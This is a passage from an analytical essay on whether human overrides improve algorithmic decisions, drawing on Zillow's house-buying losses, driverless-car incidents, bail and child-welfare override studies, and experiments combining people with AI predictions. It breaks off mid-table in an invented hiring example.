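If the allegations are true, a rough calculation suggests that the managers' additions could account for half of Zillow's loss or more, although some of the offers may not have included one. According to the 2024 order, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 houses and losing up to $569 million, or up to about $32,000 per house. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold 3,032 houses in the third quarter, and its revenue from those sales implies an average price of about $387,000. An addition of 4% to 8% at that price is between $15,000 and $31,000.

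Zillow's lawyers denied that the company had committed fraud, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million, but a court must still approve the settlement (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). No trial has therefore tested the investors' account.

The managers' reasoning was understandable, because they believed the whole market was rising faster than the models predicted. But they also had a purchasing target to meet, which gave them a reason to see the models as too cautious. In June 2021 Zillow had updated its main valuation model to react faster to market trends. If the update fixed part of the problem, the managers' additions corrected for that part a second time.

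Higher offers also attract houses that are worth less than the offer. Suppose that two houses look identical in Zillow's data, but one is worth $300,000 and the other is worth $340,000 because it has a better view. An offer of $320,000 equals their average value. If the owners know what their houses are worth, only the owner of the cheaper one will accept, and Zillow will lose $20,000 because the seller had information that the algorithm lacked.

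Zillow's rival Opendoor bought 15,181 houses in the same quarter, 79% more than in the quarter before, according to RISMedia (2021). This suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow Offers to fail. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the housing market slowed, so its purchases in 2021 are weak evidence that it could forecast prices better than Zillow.

### Driverless cars

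In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's developers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, although people commonly cross streets this way.

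Uber had put a safety driver in the car for such situations, but the driver was looking at a phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Automation bias may partly explain the distraction, since a supervisor has little reason to keep watching a car that nearly always drives well.

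Companies that now carry passengers without a driver rely on remote staff instead. A car from Waymo, the largest American operator, can send a question to a person when a situation is unclear, and then continues driving itself. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars stood in the road until they got an answer.

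Remote help works best when cars get into difficulty at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can just about keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask four times an hour, the company needs 67 people. A human driver may also hesitate at a junction where the lights are out, but doesn't have to wait for someone else to decide.

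In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before it hit the child, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo has an obvious interest in that comparison, but without one, readers could not tell from a report of the collision whether a person would have done better.

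Crash rates are more informative than single incidents. In 2025 researchers at Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Deaths are too rare to compare over that distance. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would have caused less than one death on average.

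These rates are averages, so the cars could still do worse than human drivers in some rare conditions. The rates also count only crashes, so they leave out a car that blocks a road during a blackout unless something hits it.

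## Records of real overrides: judges, child-welfare screeners and managers

Courts, child-welfare agencies and employers hold records of many thousands of routine decisions in which a person saw a recommendation and could reject it. The case for human review depends on whether people who override a recommendation are right more often than the model would have been, and these records can help answer that. In the most thorough study, of bail judges, most judges were not right more often than the model. Studies of child-welfare screeners had results more favourable to people, though they did not measure accuracy in the same way.

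### Bail judges in a large American city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 2025 published version has the same main results. A points formula scored each defendant on facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended release for 84% of defendants and detention for the rest.

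The judges could override the formula for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. The overrides changed which defendants were detained but barely changed the total, since the judges detained 17% of all defendants and the formula would have detained 16%.

A simple count of successes would overstate how well the judges did. The paper's averages imply that about 29% of the defendants they released against the formula's advice missed court or were arrested again, compared with about 14% of those they released on its advice. Counting the other 71% as correct overrides would give the judges too much credit, because the formula recommends detention at risks well below 50%, so most of the people it would detain would have attended court and avoided arrest if released. We can't count successes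 among the harsh overrides at all, since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done.

Angelova and colleagues therefore asked whether each judge could have released the same number of people with less misconduct by following the formula's ranking. Let M be the share of a judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Let A be the share who would have done so if the formula had chosen the same number of people to release. The effect of the judge's discretion is

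Δ = M − A

A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. A judge who is stricter than the formula but agrees with its ranking has a Δ of zero, so the measure does not penalise strictness or leniency.

A is hard to measure because it includes people whom the formula would have released but the judge detained. This is the selective-labels problem again, and the researchers again relied on the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that, among all defendants with risk scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if a judge released the whole group. A formula with that cut-off would release exactly this group, so the same estimate applies to the formula. Repeating the calculation at other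 cut-offs gives a figure for A at every judge's release rate.

The line does not have to extend far for defendants with low scores, because at least one judge generally released all of them. It is less reliable for the riskiest defendants. If some fact is so alarming that every judge detains the defendant, there are no outcomes to show how such people behave when released, and these may be the clearest exceptions. Angelova and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming the best and worst possible behaviour from the defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula.

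Their main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Together these figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. The 9% is very rough, because a standard error of 1 point in the 14.7% becomes about 6 points in the 9%.

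The 90% estimate also has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share of judges who beat the formula could be close to zero or more than a fifth. But the differences between judges were not just luck. When a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the formula's, the rate in the second half averaged 0.69 points above it.

The judges also do not seem to have accepted more misconduct for the sake of some other goal. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges did not generally give up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of them produced a smaller racial gap than the formula among defendants who posed the same risk, and the more accurate judges tended to be in that third.

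### What the better judges did differently

To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The better group contained every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the formula, so it probably included some who did not beat it. Its average misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the formula's, and the other group's was 3.5 points above. Some of that gap may be luck, because they used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare the groups.

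The two groups overrode the formula about equally often and had similar experience and politics. Judges with a past career in law enforcement were less likely to be in the better group, but no other personal characteristic clearly mattered. The groups also used the facts in the formula in almost the same way. To show this, the researchers fitted a model to each group's decisions, using only those facts, and estimated how well the court would have done by following each model. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the formula. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

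In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate exceptions from inconsistency. This comparison comes close to doing so. The worse judges trailed the formula by 3.5 points, of which only 0.7 came from how they usually weighed the recorded facts. Most of the rest came from departures from their usual pattern. The better judges' departures made their decisions more accurate, which suggests that they had noticed something relevant.

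Judges in this city had little opportunity to gather private information in court, because they usually decided before the hearing, on the basis of a written report. The hearing took less than five minutes by video link, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The private information was mostly in the report, which included details the formula ignored, such as a full description of the charge and a court officer's warnings about the defendant. Compared with the better judges, the worse ones were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much, and more willing to release people despite warnings that did predict misconduct. A judge who questioned defendants at length might learn more, or might only form more misleading impressions.

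The judges also reacted to striking events. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The rate fell by 5.6 points in the worse group of judges and did not fall in the better group. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is of borderline statistical significance. The reaction was much stronger towards non-white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, so the additional people detained do not seem to have been the dangerous ones.

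The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol treatment more often, and set money bail less often. Money bail requires a guess about what the defendant can afford, and a wrong guess may keep a low-risk person in jail. When the researchers surveyed 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and finances, and less to race. If treatment and supervision prevented misconduct, some of the better judges may have improved their results by changing what defendants did rather than by predicting it better.

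### Judges' own rules

A judge who overrides an algorithm may be applying a rule they use for everyone rather than responding to an unusual fact. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examined this using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After hearing from both sides, the magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require money. For each magistrate, the researchers found all the small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. They then identified the cases that all of those trees got wrong.

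These made up about 18% of cases overall, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates. The researchers read the files of 100 and found an explanation for each. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details that the database lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which was a good reason to disregard the missed date. Two other cases had the same recorded charge, but one assault was much more severe.

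This suggests that private information affects a substantial minority of bail decisions. It is weaker evidence that the information improved those decisions, because the study compared them with rules, not with what defendants later did. A reader could also find some detail in almost any file that the database omits, but that detail may not be what influenced the magistrate.

For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of decisions once the unexplained cases were removed. Removing those cases made this result easier to achieve. More importantly, the trees differed between magistrates. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call much of this difference stable pattern noise.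 If a county gave these magistrates a formula, many of their overrides would probably reflect such standing disagreements, for instance about how to treat young defendants, rather than anything unusual in the case.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at the Department of Human Services decide which reports about children the county should investigate. An algorithm gives them a risk score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes two studies of their decisions, both more encouraging than the evidence from bail.

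De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Human review cannot work without this tendency, but the tendency does not establish that the overrides helped on balance. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and that screeners override 40% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They would then reject 20 wrong scores and 95 correct ones. Under the break-even rule, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

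Cheng and colleagues found that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. This is strong evidence that the screeners did not simply reproduce the algorithm's racial disparity.

Screeners can narrow a racial gap without making more accurate decisions. If an algorithm would select 60% of reports about Black children and 40% of those about white children, and screeners select 52% and 43%, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 9. If the screeners dropped reports about Black children who were safe and added reports about white children who were in danger, both fairness and accuracy improved. If they dropped and added reports at random, the gap would shrink just as much, but some endangered children would lose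 an investigation. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what became of the children whose reports were dropped or added.

### Kentucky: what a recommendation adds to a score

Whether people override a recommendation depends partly on who will take the blame for a mistake. A change in Kentucky law provided an unusual chance to study this. Judges there could already hear from a court officer whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still override it by giving the officer a reason over the telephone, which could be as short as "flight risk".

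Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 decisions before and after the change. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a starting level of 31%, for defendants at low and moderate risk relative to those at high risk, for whom the law made no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To isolate the recommendation, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, which lay between scores of 13 and 14. Judges were already more lenient just below the boundary before the law, partly because of the label "moderate". Afterwards the difference grew:

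effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% avoided money bail, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a rise of about 40%. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjustment for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised leniency by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it was based on a risk level they already knew, which suggests that they cared about more than the prediction. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can blame the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Even defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose low risk was obvious without a score, avoided money bail about 15 percentage points more often after the law.

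Even after rising 15 points from 31%, the share of covered defendants for whom judges followed the recommendation was only about 46%. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates. One reason may be that some of the defendants who no longer had to post money would have paid and gone free anyway.

Most of these departures did not concern unusual defendants. The legislature had recommended leniency for 90% of defendants, whereas judges had previously been lenient with about a third. To match that practice, it would have had to recommend leniency only up to a score of 3, instead of 13. Judges who disagreed with the policy could show it only by departing from the recommendation in individual cases.

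Albright's 2024 version of the paper reports that the recommendation raised leniency by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at similar scores. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. Judges followed the recommendation about 4 points less for every 10-point increase in the Black share of their cases. An override policy can therefore widen a racial gap across a state even if each judge applies it evenly. In Allegheny County, by contrast, human discretion narrowed a racial gap. Neither result shows whether the overrides were accurate.

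### Managers and doctors

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) compared managers who often overruled a hiring test with managers who rarely did. Angelova and colleagues summarise the result as showing that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall. If managers overruled the test mainly because they had spotted real talent that it missed, those who did so more often should have hired better people. The comparison does not show that every override is a mistake, because a manager who makes very few may be choosing only the clearest exceptions. In the bail study, by contrast, judges' override rates did not predict their performance.

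Doctors depart from medical guidelines for reasons similar to those for overriding algorithms, although guidelines are not predictions for an individual. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. If so, some departures reflect expertise, although a doctor may also be overconfident about a relative's case.

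### Why the results differ

Extra information may explain some good overrides, since a child-welfare screener may hear things from a caller that no database contains. Access to information alone does not explain why some bail judges did better than others, because most worked from a short report, and the better and worse judges had the same kind. They differed in which details they used and how consistently they used them. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding to the formula the details that the better judges found useful, as Dawes and colleagues recommended in 1993.

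People also need feedback to learn which facts matter, and judges get none on the defendants they detain. The violent arrests that upset judges were not useful feedback on their own decisions, because a different judge had usually released the defendant. Angelova and colleagues propose telling judges about the private characteristics of released defendants who went on to misbehave. That could strengthen the selective memory that Grove and Meehl warned about, unless judges also heard about similar defendants who returned to court as ordered.

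Incentives can make overrides more or less frequent without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that public scrutiny made judges seeking re-election much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates among defendants barely changed.

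Judges override some risk scores for reasons other than prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may accept that a young person is more likely to reoffend and still think that youth deserves mercy. Counting later arrests would score that decision as a mistake, even if the judge fully accepted the formula's estimate of the risk. The bail study is a fairer test of prediction than a study of sentencing would be, because the law allowed the bail judges only one goal.

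### How many exceptions to allow

If people override the algorithm in more cases than are unusual, some of those overrides must fall on ordinary cases. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had an override rate of 18%. If 5% of defendants had been real exceptions, and the judges had spotted every one, 13 of every 18 overrides would still have fallen on ordinary cases. Some organisations limit overrides, either formally or because places and supervisors' time are scarce.

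Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a person should use a limited number. In their model, a caseworker faces a series of cases and can depart from the standard rule only a few times. Let V(t, k) be the expected total benefit with t cases to come and k overrides left. With t cases remaining, including the present one, the caseworker should override now only if the gain is at least

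V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

A caseworker with a limited number of overrides should use one only when it gains more than saving it would. Suppose a caseworker has one override left for two cases, and half of all cases offer no gain. In one office, every worthwhile override gains 1 unit. In another, 90% of them gain 0.4 units and 10% gain 6.4, so the average is also 1. In both offices, saving the override for the second case gains 0.5 units on average. The caseworker in the first office should therefore use it on the first case if that case offers any gain, which happens half the time. The caseworker in the second office should use it on the first case only if the gain is 6.4, which happens 5% of the time.

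Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same number does not change the best rate of overriding. If every case in a hospital matters ten times as much as every case in a school, then using an override and saving it for a later case are both worth ten times as much in the hospital. A caseworker should wait longer to use an override only when a few cases matter far more than the rest.

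The caseworker in this model always knows the size of the gain from an override and never mistakes a loss for a gain. Real reviewers do make that mistake, and for them a limit on overrides has a different purpose. It reduces the harm from a poor judge's overrides by making them rarer, but it also stops a good judge from making some useful ones. That loss is smallest if reviewers give up their least valuable overrides first, which requires them to know which of their hunches are weak.

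Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. They reconstructed a standard rule from the placements and treated departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, so a household's chance of being treated as an exception depended partly on when it asked for help. The model predicts that caseworkers will use overrides early when gains are fairly even, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

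## Experiments that put people and predictions together

On average, people make better decisions with an AI system's help than without it, but the two together do worse than whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, they compared people alone, the system alone, and people using the system. Records of real overrides rarely allow this comparison, because they don't show what the same people would have decided without a recommendation.

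Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the results to put different tasks on one scale. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

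| Experiments included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance. Even so, results were significantly better for creative tasks than for choices between options. Decisions on bail, loans and diagnoses are choices between options.

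The last two rows matter more for human review. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

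A rough calculation, which assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, suggests that people were better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's with the birds than with the hotel reviews. Exactly one of the two would have been right for about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, people chose the right answer in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

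These results are averages over whole tasks, so they would not show whether a radiologist who is worse than the software overall might still be better on a few unusual scans. The most direct test of unusual cases is a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises. The study used three difficult tasks and examples unlike the AI's training data. People working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, even though people are supposed to be most useful on such examples.

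### Newer systems and the chance to learn

Later AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's October 2026 update on generative AI, found that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. They still did better than people alone, by 0.53.

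The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, but only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second company's model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models older than those now available.

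Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task. These experiments also differed from the others in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

The results may also have been poor because participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment gave people 30 cases in one session, without practice and without telling them whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on outcomes.

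Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its predictions. With explanations and feedback, people and AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two alone, though that gain could be due to chance. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below it. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for new ones that do.

People would learn little about rare cases even from good feedback. If 1% of cases are unusual, someone who judges 30 cases has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one unusual case.

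### Radiologists with more information

Extra information should never harm someone who uses it correctly, because that person can always ignore it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the radiologists and patients from the earlier study of rare findings. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. In some conditions they also saw the CheXpert software's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the software used.

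Measured against the judgements of a panel of five specialists, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUC from 0.85 for the software alone to 0.88. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the software's.

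Seeing the patient's history did reduce the radiologists' average distance from the panel's verdict, by 4%. This supports the claim that people can use information a model lacks, but the panel had read the same histories, which may explain some of the gain.

The average for the AI predictions concealed two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the software was confident that a condition was absent and worse when the software was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to how the radiologists combined the evidence. In a simplified version of their model, a radiologist who sees a prediction revises the odds of disease as follows:

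new odds = own odds × Lᵇ

L measures the strength of the software's evidence. If L is 4, the software is four times as likely to make this prediction when the patient has the disease as when the patient does not. The radiologist gives that evidence a weight of b, which should be 1.

Suppose a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance of disease at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the software's prediction has an L of 4. If the software has found separate evidence, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If it is only reacting to the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 50%. The experiment suggests that radiologists treat the software's evidence as separate but give it too little weight. With a b of 0.5, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%, which is too low if the evidence is separate and too high if the software is reacting to the same shadow.

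Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, it is best to assign most cases to either the radiologist alone or the software alone, and only a few to a radiologist who has seen the software's prediction.

Most of the cases were not unusual. The researchers excluded children and poor-quality images, and their main results cover two broad categories of finding. Some of the X-rays on which the software was uncertain may have been difficult but not rare. Still, a hospital would most want a doctor's judgement when the software is uncertain, and showing doctors the uncertain predictions made their judgement worse.

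### Two scores for the same applicant

Admissions officers at a selective American university reacted much less to the model scores they saw. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made test scores optional and wanted another quick signal to help staff decide what to read first. Researchers built two models that predicted admission from past decisions and rated each applicant from 1 to 10. They used the same method for both, but trained one on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'.

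The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on earlier applicants, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the new applicants, an example of predictive multiplicity. The researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers for each applicant, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The score shown was chosen at random, so the two groups were alike on average apart from that score. The officers' judgement kept most of the arbitrary variation between the models from affecting admissions. If they had simply followed the scores, the random choice would have determined many applicants' chances.

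The score may still have had an effect. The margin of error allows for an increase of about 1 percentage point in the admission rate, which would be substantial when only 4% of these applicants got in. For the roughly 4,000 applicants whose scores differed by three to six points, the published figures imply admission rates of 3.4% with the higher score and 2.5% with the lower. Chance could explain that difference too, and the results for individual score gaps showed no consistent pattern.

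The experiment also cannot show that the officers made good decisions. Selective admissions has no agreed right answer to check them against, and a committee choosing at random would have been just as unaffected by the scores. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but discounted small differences. The university had told them to treat it as a rough guide.

A tool that people largely ignore can do little harm or good. The same paper cites a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in which giving judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

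The disputed applicants made up nearly three-quarters of the total, so they were not edge cases. The models disagreed most about people in the middle of the scale and least about those at either end. A test of unusual applicants would need to select people unlike anyone in the training data, whether or not the models agreed about them.

### What university advisers knew

Unlike most participants in experiments, advisers at Georgia State University could talk to the people concerned. The university randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to ordinary advising or to an intensive programme. In the programme, software flagged students at risk, and specially trained advisers met them regularly and decided how to help. After six years the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. None of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit, and some had struggled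 to put the programme into practice.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often the programme's advisers may have acted on information an algorithm would lack. After each meeting, the advisers had recorded what they did from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's timetable or warning about slow progress. The researchers paired students who had looked nearly identical at enrolment, then created artificial datasets by randomly swapping the interventions within pairs.

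If the advisers had acted only on the recorded facts and their interventions had had no effect, swapping would have made no systematic difference to how well the interventions predicted students' later grades or whether they stayed enrolled. For five of the 20 types of intervention, the real data predicted one of these outcomes significantly better than the swapped data did. Those five types accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions (67%), which is the basis for the estimate that two-thirds drew on information outside the algorithm.

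That figure counts every intervention of the five kinds, including those advisers made routinely. The test can also give a positive result for reasons other than an adviser's expertise. An intervention may itself have changed a student's grades, or a student who asked for help with next term's timetable may already have been planning to return. Schechtman and colleagues therefore describe the interventions as only potentially expert.

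The estimate also depends on what information the algorithm is assumed to have. The researchers had no record of the software's risk scores, so they used facts known when students enrolled instead. A poor first-term grade therefore counts as outside information, although software could easily use it.

The advisers' notes are more convincing evidence of private information. One adviser learned that a student had a health condition that made walking difficult, and chose courses with classrooms close together, which is nearly a literal broken-leg cue. But much of what the advisers acted on was routine. In 109 of the 166 instances where they gave a reason for asking a student to book an appointment, the reason was low engagement, such as missed meetings. The university could add missed meetings to the software's data. The statistical test is also least able to detect expertise in rare interventions,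 which might include help for an unusual student.

The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising. To measure the value of the advisers' discretion, the university would have had to assign some students to advisers who could choose how to respond and others to advisers who had to follow the software.

### Trusting a machine too little or too much

People make two opposite errors with algorithms. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than the alternative. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

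Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated algorithm aversion in 2015. According to Sele and Chugunova's summary in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants who had no feedback on a superior algorithm's performance either preferred its advice or were indifferent to it, while those who learned that it could make mistakes became averse to it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people forgive one another's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

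This complicates the case for feedback, because seeing outcomes may teach people when to trust an algorithm or may just put them off using it. Any algorithm that predicts uncertain events will make visible mistakes, so aversion can develop even without unusual cases. But one spectacular failure in an unusual case could lead an organisation to abandon a formula that outperforms its staff in all the ordinary ones.

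Sele and Chugunova's experiment found signs of automation bias. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school pupils had scored on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and a recommended prediction, which came from either a statistical model or another person. The model's and the person's recommendations for the same pupil differed by at most 2 percentile points, and participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the recommendations, while the other could adjust them.

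Participants adjusted the model's recommendations about as often as the other person's, but their changes were smaller, averaging about 10.5 points for the model and 11.4 for the person. The quality of the advice did not justify this difference.

Overall, the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 points to 18.0. Participants were also less likely to adjust the least accurate quarter of recommendations (60%, compared with 64% of the rest), and the changes they made to these were smaller (9.6 points, compared with 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that participants failed to act as an "emergency brake". Participants still strongly favoured keeping a human in the loop when algorithms make important decisions.

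The monitors' job was nearly impossible because they saw only the facts that the model used and never learned whether their changes had helped. A recommendation could be 30 points off because a pupil with an ordinary profile had done surprisingly well, and nothing in the profile would have revealed the error. The worst errors therefore did not necessarily occur in cases that a monitor could recognise as unusual. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners, by contrast, may have had information that the algorithm lacked.

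High rates of agreement with an algorithm are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without having to record a judgement of their own. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of its predictions of reoffending prove correct (its positive predictive value).

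The staff's frequent agreement with the tool looks like automation bias, but it could partly reflect how rare reoffending is. If the tool rates most prisoners as low risk and most of them do not reoffend, staff should usually agree with it. Cases in which staff had good evidence that the tool was wrong are more informative, but the overall rate of agreement does not separate them from the rest.

### Advice aimed at people's mistakes

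Most of these systems give people the prediction that would be best if it were final. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that developers should instead choose the recommendations that lead to the best final decisions, given how people respond. They cite an earlier review in which people with an algorithm's help outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

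An invented example shows what a different design could achieve. Suppose a manager assesses 100 applicants, 50 with conventional careers and 50 with unconventional ones. The manager judges 90% of the first group correctly and half of the second, while an algorithm judges 75% of each group correctly.

| Who decides | Conventional (50) | Unconventional (50) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 45 | 25 | 70 |
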